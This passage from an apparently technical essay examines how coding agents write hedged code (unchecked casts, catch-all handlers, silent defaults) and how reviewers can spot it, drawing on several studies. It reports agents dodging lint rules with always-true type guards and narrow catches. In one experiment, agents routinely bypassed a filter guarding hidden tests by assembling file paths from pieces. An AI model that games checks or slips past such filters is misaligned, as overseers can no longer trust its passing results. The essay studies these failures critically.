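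`no-unsafe-type-assertion` closes this route, since a cast from `unknown` to `Date` narrows the type. The agent still has another:

```ts
function isDate(value: unknown): value is Date {
  return true;
}
```

TypeScript lets programmers write their own type tests but doesn't check that they are correct. After `if (isDate(invoice.due))`, the compiler treats the text as a date, and none of the rules in the table flags it. A reviewer can at least spot a type test more easily than a cast in the middle of a line.

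Rules about exceptions have similar gaps. If Pylint rejects `except Exception`, an agent can catch `KeyError`, `TypeError`, `ValueError` and `AttributeError` instead and still return 0, which satisfies the rule but swallows most of the same bugs. JavaScript's usual rule against empty blocks allows a `catch` that contains only a comment.

The rules still have some use despite these gaps. An agent that runs into the ban on `any` may well write the conversion, and even a poor workaround often leaves something specific to search for. But a clean linter report is evidence only that the code avoids certain patterns.

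### Measurements sent to the agent while it works

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested what happens when an agent receives measurements of its code during a long task. After each turn in which the agent changed code, the paper's tool sent it a short message. The complexity report listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, and the coverage report listed changed lines that the agent's own tests didn't run.

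Both reports came with general advice on writing readable, testable code, so some agents received only the advice, as a reminder without measurements. Others received no messages. This design separates the effect of the measurements from the effect of being told repeatedly to write better code. The researchers ran four models on three sets of Python tasks. These are the results on SlopCodeBench, where lower erosion means that complexity is less concentrated:

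| Model | Change in erosion from the reminder | Erosion with the reminder | Further change from complexity reports | Change in hidden tests passed, with both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 | −2.4 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 | −5.8 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 | −2.8 points |

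The complexity reports removed nearly all the erosion that was left after the reminder. Agents edited 87–94% of the functions that the reports named, and by the end 94–97% of them met the limit. The reminder also reduced erosion, and for Haiku it accounted for most of the reduction. In the logging study, agents often didn't follow an instruction that they had received once, or perhaps not at all. Here they received advice repeatedly, immediately after writing the code it applied to. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to timing alone, but repeating a rule about fallbacks after each edit would be easy to try.

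The simpler structure didn't produce more correct programs. None of the changes in the last column is clearly different from zero. A joint analysis of the four models suggests that agents did slightly worse on SlopCodeBench when they received both reports, with about 18% lower odds of passing a hidden test. On the other two sets of tasks, the average effect was slightly positive but also compatible with zero.

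Part of the improvement in structure came from moving code around. An agent can get a function under the limit by splitting it up, without removing any branches. When Chapados and colleagues put functions that were called only once back into their callers, 8–18% of the reduction in erosion remained on SlopCodeBench for the three models other than Haiku. Splitting a function can still make it easier to read and test. The change was also more than cosmetic, since the same three models reduced total branching by 14–21% on these tasks.

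Casts, catches and default values were not among the outcomes, and a limit on complexity could even encourage some of them. Here are two versions of `shipping_cost`:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):          # complexity 2
    if order["country"] not in RATES:
        raise ValueError(f"no rate for {order['country']}")
    return RATES[order["country"]] * order["weight_kg"]

def shipping_cost(order):          # complexity 1
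    return RATES.get(order["country"], 0) * order["weight_kg"]
```

The first version stops on the order marked "UK", and the second ships it free. The second scores better because a default inside a lookup doesn't count as a decision. An agent that needs to reduce a function's score from 7 to 6 could make this edit.

The coverage report addresses the problem more directly, since tests rarely run the error handling in agents' code. But on its own it didn't reduce erosion, and on SlopCodeBench it increased erosion for three of the four models. Running a handler also doesn't check that its result is correct. If an agent covers `return 0` with a test that expects 0, the handler counts as covered, and the test will fail when someone fixes the fault.

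The experiment also produced unplanned evidence about bans. On one set of tasks, a filter blocked file paths containing certain words, to keep agents away from hidden tests and finished code. Agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. On the other two sets, the operating system enforced the separation and blocked every attempt. A ban on the word `any` has the same weakness as the filter, because the agent can still bypass type checking without writing that word.

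### Suppressions that leave the fault visible

An agent adding types to an old program should sometimes leave a type error in place, because fixing the bug behind it would change the program's existing behaviour, which other code may depend on. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) presents a system that uses agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add type annotations to JavaScript projects so that TypeScript can check them.

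After every edit, the system compiles the file to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the compiled version of the original. An edit that only adds types leaves the output unchanged. If the agent has added a `?? 0`, a guard or a `try` block, the outputs differ and the system alerts the agent, without needing any tests.

When an agent can't resolve an error without changing the program's behaviour, it adds a `@ts-expect-error` comment. If the error reveals a bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. If the code is valid but TypeScript can't describe it, the comment explains why. A marked bug might look like this:

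```js
// @ts-expect-error BUG, please review: "totl" should probably be "total"
if (order.totl > 100) applyDiscount(order);
```

The comment silences the checker, as a cast to `any` would, but it also records what is wrong. The discount still never applies, but someone can now search for the reason. Once someone corrects the spelling, TypeScript will report the comment as unused.

Pohle ran the system on two company projects with 81,000 lines in total. It dealt with all 633 type errors, many of them by suppression, in 20 minutes for about $25. The same task had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day. The agents left 383 suppressions that Pohle judged necessary and 26 that better tracing could have avoided, for instance where an agent silenced the same bug at several places that used a value instead of once at its source. Pohle gives no figures for how many comments marked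 bugs, or how often the agents correctly told a bug from a valid pattern.

The comparison proves that the program behaves as it did before, but not that the new types are correct, because compilation removes a false cast just as it removes a correct one. The method also needs an original whose behaviour should stay the same, so it can't check a new feature. Pohle has tested only the first of three planned phases. The last will turn on strict null checks, where agents would be most likely to add guards and defaults. Pohle expects to need regression tests for that phase because the code itself will have to change.

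### Trials on hedged code and trials on related faults

Most of the measured evidence for these remedies comes from neighbouring problems:

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Hedged code among the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for fewer checks and casts, in SlopCodeBench | Redundancy, complexity and tests passed | Partly, mixed with other redundant code |
| Instruction to stop and explain a flawed test, in ImpossibleBench | Cheating on tests | No |
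| Instructions about logging | Whether the agent complied | No |
| Reports during the run | Complexity, coverage and tests passed | No |
| Comparison of compiled output | Type errors and suppressions | Suppressions only |

AgenticTyper provides the closest evidence on type escapes, because Pohle counted the suppressions and judged which were avoidable. But no agents did the same work without the comparison, so the trial can't show how many hidden changes the comparison prevented. For exceptions and default values, the closest evidence comes from the SlopCodeBench prompt. It reduced redundancy, but the results don't show whether the agents had removed any checks.

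The linter rules would be the easiest remedy to test properly. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without a ban on `any`, then count every unchecked cast, including double casts and empty type tests. They could also run the finished programs on data of the wrong type. Fewer silent failures would show that the ban had worked, but fewer `any`s alone would not, because the agents might just have written `unknown` instead.

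## How a reviewer can tell robust code from hedged code

A linter can find every `except Exception` in a change, but a reviewer still has to decide which handlers belong there. The reviewer can settle most cases by asking a few questions about each check, handler or default value. The same questions work for code that people wrote.

### Questions about a check, a handler or a default

A reviewer can start by asking which failure a defensive line is meant to handle. Its author should be able to name one, such as "the mail server is down". If the only answer is "anything that might go wrong", the handler also covers misspelled field names and other bugs, and a response that suits an outage rarely suits a bug. *The Error Model* (Duffy, 2016) criticised most programming languages for handling bugs and recoverable errors in the same way. Duffy's team separated them in Midori, an experimental operating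 system at Microsoft. A bug ended the whole process at once, while a recoverable error raised an exception that the compiler tracked.

The reviewer next asks whether that failure can happen here, which depends on where the value comes from. If another function in the program built the list and the types are accurate, `if (items)` is always true and the reviewer can delete the check. If the value came from a file, a user or another service, its declared type is only what the programmer expected. When it is hard to be sure, as with the HBase timestamp, a check that stops the program with a clear message is an easy compromise.

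If the failure can happen, the reviewer can ask whether this code can do anything useful about it. It might retry, prompt the user again or get the same information elsewhere. Otherwise, it should pass the error to its caller. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes passing errors on as the preferred approach for Amazon's cloud services, whose client software has built-in retries.

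A reviewer can next check whether the code reports the failure to its caller. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in late 2025 and recorded what went wrong. In a journal app, a user clicked a button to summarise an entry and the request failed. The code caught the error but only wrote it to the developer console, which ordinary users never open, so the page kept showing "Generating…".

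A reviewer also needs to check separately whether any fallback value the code returns is true. In another failure from the journal app, the agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request for a summary failed and the user got a fixed text beginning "Today was a good day". A reviewer can test a fallback by turning it into a sentence. "This word has appeared 0 times so far" is true of a new word, but "This order costs £0 to ship" is false of the order marked "UK".

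The reviewer can then check whether an operator would see the failure. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* allows monitoring only three kinds of output: a page, which calls a person immediately; a ticket, which someone should deal with within days; and a log, which is kept for later analysis. It likens emailing alerts and hoping someone notices the important ones to throwing them away. The handler that logs a warning when an emailed receipt fails is adequate if one receipt is lost, but not if all of them are. Opening a ticket whenever more than 2% of an hour's receipts fail, for example, would expose a misspelled field name within the hour.

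Finally, a reviewer can check whether any test triggers the failure. Most error handling in agents' code has never run in a test, so nobody knows whether it works.

A check can do badly on some of these questions and still be worth keeping. A reviewer with little time should start by asking whether the fallback value is incorrect and whether the caller is unaware that anything failed, because a fallback gives a silent wrong result only when both are true.

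A cast has no branch for failure, so most of these questions don't apply to it. A reviewer can instead ask what evidence shows that the value has the type in the cast.

### The account-plan code, reviewed and rewritten

Here again is the code that turned every customer into a free one after another team renamed `plan` to `tier`:

```ts
type User = { id: string; plan: "free" | "pro" };

const user = (await response.json()) as User;
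const plan = user?.plan ?? "free";
```

The evidence for the cast is that a programmer once looked at a reply and wrote `User` to match it. That was good evidence on the day, but nothing in the program checks any later reply. The two guards do no better:

| Question | `user?.` | `?? "free"` |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure is it for? | An empty reply | A user without a plan |
| Can it happen? | Yes, because the service is outside the program | Yes, although `User` rules it out |
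| Can this code do anything useful? | No | No, because only the accounts service knows the plan |
| Does the caller learn of it? | No | No |
| Is the fallback value true? | It leads to "free", which may be false | Only for customers on the free plan |
| Would an operator see it? | No | No |
| Does a test trigger it? | Probably not | Yes, and the test expects "free" |

The program can't prevent the failure or repair it, so the sensible response is to detect it where the data enters and report it:

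```ts
class BadAccountReply extends Error {}

function parseUser(reply: unknown): User {
  if (typeof reply === "object" && reply !== null && "id" in reply && "plan" in reply) {
    const { id, plan } = reply;
    if (typeof id === "string" && (plan === "free" || plan === "pro")) return { id, plan };
  }
  throw new BadAccountReply(`unexpected reply: ${JSON.stringify(reply)}`);
}

const { plan } = parseUser(await response.json());
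```

The reply now has the type `unknown`, and once the tests have passed, the compiler can work out for itself that `id` is text and `plan` is one of two words, and no cast is necessary. Both `?.` and `?? "free"` are gone, because a plan that has come through `parseUser` can't be missing. The error has its own class, so a caller can recognise this failure and let others pass. (If replies contain personal data, the message should list only the names of the fields.)

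After the rename, the first request stops with an error that includes `{"id":"u17","tier":"pro"}`, so anyone who reads it can see what happened. Customers get an error page, which is worse for them in the first few minutes than a few locked features. But someone will probably fix it the same day, and the program hasn't overwritten the record of which customers pay.

Checking replies this strictly has a real drawback. If the accounts service adds a third plan called "team", `parseUser` rejects customers on that plan, while looser code might accept them. But the program has no rule for what those customers may use, so whatever looser code did with them would be a guess. `parseUser` ignores extra fields, so the service can add those freely.

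### Delete the guard, then inject the fault

When reading the code doesn't settle what a check does, two quick experiments can help. One is to delete the check and run the type checker and the tests. If everything still passes, either the check can never fire or no test reaches it. The original code, for example, still passes when `user?.plan` is changed to `user.plan`.

If deleting a check makes a test fail, the reviewer should read the test before restoring the check, because the test may only repeat what the code did when someone wrote the test. For example, deleting `?? "free"` breaks the test that expects a user without a plan to come out as "free". If the company has a rule that accounts without a plan are free, the default is correct and the type `User` is wrong, because it should allow the plan to be missing. If there is no such rule, both the default and the test should go.

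The other experiment is to cause the failure and see what the program reports. For the account code, this means feeding it bad replies:

| Reply from the accounts service | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| `{"id":"u17","tier":"pro"}` | "free" | `BadAccountReply` |
| `{"error":"overloaded"}` | "free" | `BadAccountReply` |
| `null` | "free" | `BadAccountReply` |
| `{"id":"u17","plan":"team"}` | "team", which `User` forbids | `BadAccountReply` |
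| `{"id":"u17","plan":"pro","tier":"pro"}` | "pro" | "pro" |
| Text that isn't JSON | `SyntaxError` | `SyntaxError` |

The second row is a separate bug that occurs even when nothing has been renamed. JavaScript's usual function for requesting data, `fetch`, doesn't raise an exception when a server answers with an error status, so the original code also moves customers to the free plan whenever the accounts service is overloaded and returns the error as JSON.

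Each row can become a permanent test in a few lines:

```ts
test("reports a renamed plan field", () => {
  expect(() => parseUser({ id: "u17", tier: "pro" })).toThrow(BadAccountReply);
});
```

There is good evidence that tests like this are worth writing. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of error handling could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures they studied, even if the testers hadn't understood the system's design. Almost all the failures in their sample needed no more than three machines to reproduce, but they often needed several inputs in a particular order, and a test with one bad reply won't find failures of that kind.

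### Casts with evidence behind them

Some casts are sound because the line above has just tested the value. The compiler can follow the tests in `parseUser`, but it can't follow every test. Here is a TypeScript check for the shipping table:

```ts
const RATES = { GB: 4, FR: 6 };
type Country = keyof typeof RATES;   // "GB" or "FR"

function parseCountry(code: string): Country {
  if (!Object.hasOwn(RATES, code)) throw new Error(`no shipping rate for ${code}`);
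  return code as Country;
}
```

`Object.hasOwn` checks whether the code is in the table, but TypeScript doesn't use the result to narrow the type of `code`, so the cast does that. A reviewer can check the cast by reading two lines, and the rest of the program can then use `Country` without casts.

A cast can also correct a library whose published types are wrong. Suppose a function for reading weights returns a number, but its types promise text:

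```ts
// The types for readWeight say string, but version 2.1 returns a number.
export function weightInKg(label: string): number {
  return readWeight(label) as unknown as number;
}
```

This is the same double cast that stopped the invoice reminders, but here it makes the types more accurate. The cast matches what the library actually returns, and a test can confirm this by checking that `typeof weightInKg("3 kg")` is "number". If a later version of the library starts returning text, the test fails. Because the cast is in one small function, there is only one place to change.

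The author of a page may know that an element is a drawing canvas because the page is in the same project. That is decent evidence, though a colleague can change the page later. A cast to a broader type needs no evidence. A cast is weakest when it applies to data from outside the program and only documentation or a sample reply supports it, because another team can make it wrong without touching the code.

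### When a program should carry on

The method so far favours stopping, but there is a serious case for carrying on. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, took the idea further than any error handler does. They wrote a compiler for the language C that dealt with attempts to use memory outside the permitted area. If the program tried to write there, the compiled code discarded the value. If it tried to read, the code made one up. They compared this with a version of each program that stopped at the first such error:

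| Program | What triggers the error | Version that stops | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, a mail reader | A message with an unusual sender field | Quits at start-up, so the user can't read any mail | Cuts the sender field short in the list, but shows it in full in the message |
| Mutt, a mail reader | A folder name that becomes too long when converted | Quits before it shows anything | Reports that the folder doesn't exist and opens others |
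| Sendmail, a mail server | Waking up to check for work | Can't run at all | Delivered hundreds of thousands of messages correctly |
| Midnight Commander, a file manager | An archive containing many links | Quits | Shows the links as broken and carries on |
| Apache, a web server | Certain web addresses | Loses one process and starts another | Answers correctly |

For Pine, one odd message locked the user out of the whole mailbox, and restarting didn't help because the message was still there. Even though Apache recovers by starting new processes, the version that carried on handled 5.7 times as many legitimate requests under attack as the version that stopped.

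Made-up values did so little damage because these programs have what Rinard and colleagues call short error propagation distances. A server reads a request, answers it and moves on to the next, so an error in one request hardly affects the others. The choice of values also mattered. Midnight Commander contains a loop that would run forever unless it found a slash, so the compiler supplied small whole numbers in turn, which would eventually include the code for a slash.

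This is good evidence that stopping at every error can be the wrong choice, but it comes from five programs with known faults, and Rinard and colleagues judged for themselves whether the results were acceptable. One result was a mild silent failure in which Midnight Commander apparently showed even the first link in the archive as broken, although its name was correct.

Rinard and colleagues also set limits that exclude most hedged code. They expected the technique to suit numerical programs less well, because one error can affect much of the calculation. The missing column that GPT-5 filled with row numbers is an example. They also considered the technique less appropriate during development, when somebody is available to fix the error. They feared that developers would rely on the protection and take less care, and suggested banning it until the program is in use. Coding agents usually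 add their fallbacks during development. A team can remove failure-oblivious behaviour by recompiling the program, but must remove fallbacks scattered through the source code one at a time.

Engineers who run large services use a milder form of tolerance called graceful degradation, in which a system keeps doing its main job when something it relies on fails. In AWS's *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, a shop's front page leaves out personal recommendations if the recommendation service is down and shows everything else. A program that writes records in batches continues past a bad one, but reports to its caller which records failed and why. According to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*, Google Search prioritises higher-ranked pages under heavy load and loses some accuracy.

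The same reasoning applies to several kinds of broad catch. The handler at the top of `run_all` keeps one broken job from stopping the rest. A text editor that loads other people's plug-ins should survive a bug in one, disable that plug-in and tell the user. *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* argues more broadly that a system should be able to survive a mistake in any one component. One way is a canary deployment, which sends a new version a little of the traffic first. Isolation works better if the faulty component fails clearly instead of hiding its error, because the surrounding system can then detect when to step in.

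A program that can't read its cache can still return a correct answer by fetching the original data, but this fallback can overload the source. Gabrielson describes a case at Amazon in about 2001. The website showed shipping speeds from a cache on each web server, and a server whose cache failed queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the combined requests locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did every Amazon warehouse, because the warehouses used the same database. Without the fallback, the pages would only have lacked shipping speeds. Testing one failed cache wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the fallback was harmless until many servers used it at once.

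For this reason, Gabrielson writes that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks and runs any essential ones as often as possible in normal operation. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns that code often doesn't work if it never runs. It recommends keeping a few servers close to overload so that they regularly use the degraded mode, and alerting people when too many servers enter it. AWS recommends keeping default settings up to date and including them in tests. It makes an exception for payments, where consistent records may matter more than staying available.

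These conditions separate declared degradation from concealment. In both cases the program carries on with something less than the right answer. When degradation is declared, somebody has decided beforehand which lesser answer is acceptable, and the program makes it known that it is giving one. The account code can do this. Google advises a service that receives an implausible configuration to keep using the previous one and alert someone, and a customer's plan can work in the same way:

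```ts
async function currentPlan(id: string, response: Response) {
  try {
    const { plan } = parseUser(await response.json());
    savePlan(id, plan);
    return { plan, upToDate: true };
  } catch (error) {
    if (!(error instanceof BadAccountReply)) throw error;
    alertOperator(error);
    return { plan: lastSavedPlan(id), upToDate: false };
  }
}
```

Like the handlers that hide faults, this one catches an error and returns a value. But it handles only one named failure, and `lastSavedPlan` returns the last saved plan (it should raise an error if there isn't one). The operator gets an alert, and the caller can use `upToDate` to keep a customer's features unlocked while blocking changes to the bill. Someone who has just cancelled can keep the paid features for a while, so the company has to decide how long to use a saved plan in place of a current one. Using `?? "free"` also set a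 policy for missing plans, but nobody at the company knew about it.

### How much review agents' changes get

A method of review helps only if somebody reviews the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the pull requests in the AIDev dataset and found no recorded review for 61.4% of those from agents. This figure covers reviews by people and by machines. (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, whose work on follow-up fixes appears below, cite it as the share without human review, but that share was 84%.)

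It would be easy to conclude that people wave agents' code through. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the repositories that had both, and the difference nearly vanished:

| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
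| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The low overall figure comes from the other repositories, where the dataset has agents' requests but no human ones. Subtracting the second column from the first shows that people reviewed only about 10% of the agents' requests there. Those projects may review less, whoever wrote the code. The data also misses reviews in which a maintainer reads a change and merges it without comment.

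However, some of the recorded human involvement is minimal. A comment containing only "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as human review. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on humans' pull requests.

AI tools now do much of the reviewing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests with an AI review, and in 84% of them the same product wrote and reviewed the code. A reviewer built on the same model as the author may well share its bias toward catch-all handlers, though the study doesn't measure this.

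When people do review AI code, they report being more careful. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They found that 65% started with less trust in a pull request from an AI than in one from a person, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving it. For AI-written requests, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human ones, and they relied less on test coverage. This approach suits hedged code, which tends to pass its tests. These findings are self-reported, but observed behaviour gives them some support. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

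No published experiment seems to have tested whether defensive-looking code makes human reviewers trust a change more. The closest is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no detectable effect. Needless guards make code more complex, so they could make reviewers miss more faults even if nobody finds them reassuring. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't vary guards.

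For some reviewers, expectations about AI may matter more than whether code is labelled as AI-written. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) said they looked for different things in code with that label. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logic errors, and a false fallback value would be a logic error.

Some faults that reviewers miss lead to another pull request. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted these follow-up pull requests for merged changes from agents and people in popular projects. They looked for fixes to at least one of the same files within 30 days, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each fix repaired a problem the original change had introduced. In a check against a human annotator, 90% of the fixes the model identified were genuine.

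| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a fix within 30 days | 74 (3.7%) | 95 (2.3%) |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but it amounts to only about 13 extra fixes per thousand merges. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the change or the difficulty of the task, either of which could explain some of the difference. By contrast, revert rates were no worse for most agents than for people, but developers usually repair a small fault instead of reverting the whole change.

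This count, like the revert rates, misses any silent failure that nobody notices in time. Half of the fixes arrived in the first week. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 70% came from the agent that wrote the original. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked that each fix addressed the fault, but not how it did so. If a customer reports a crash and the agent wraps the failing line in a handler that returns a default, that could count as a fix, and it needs the same review as the original change.
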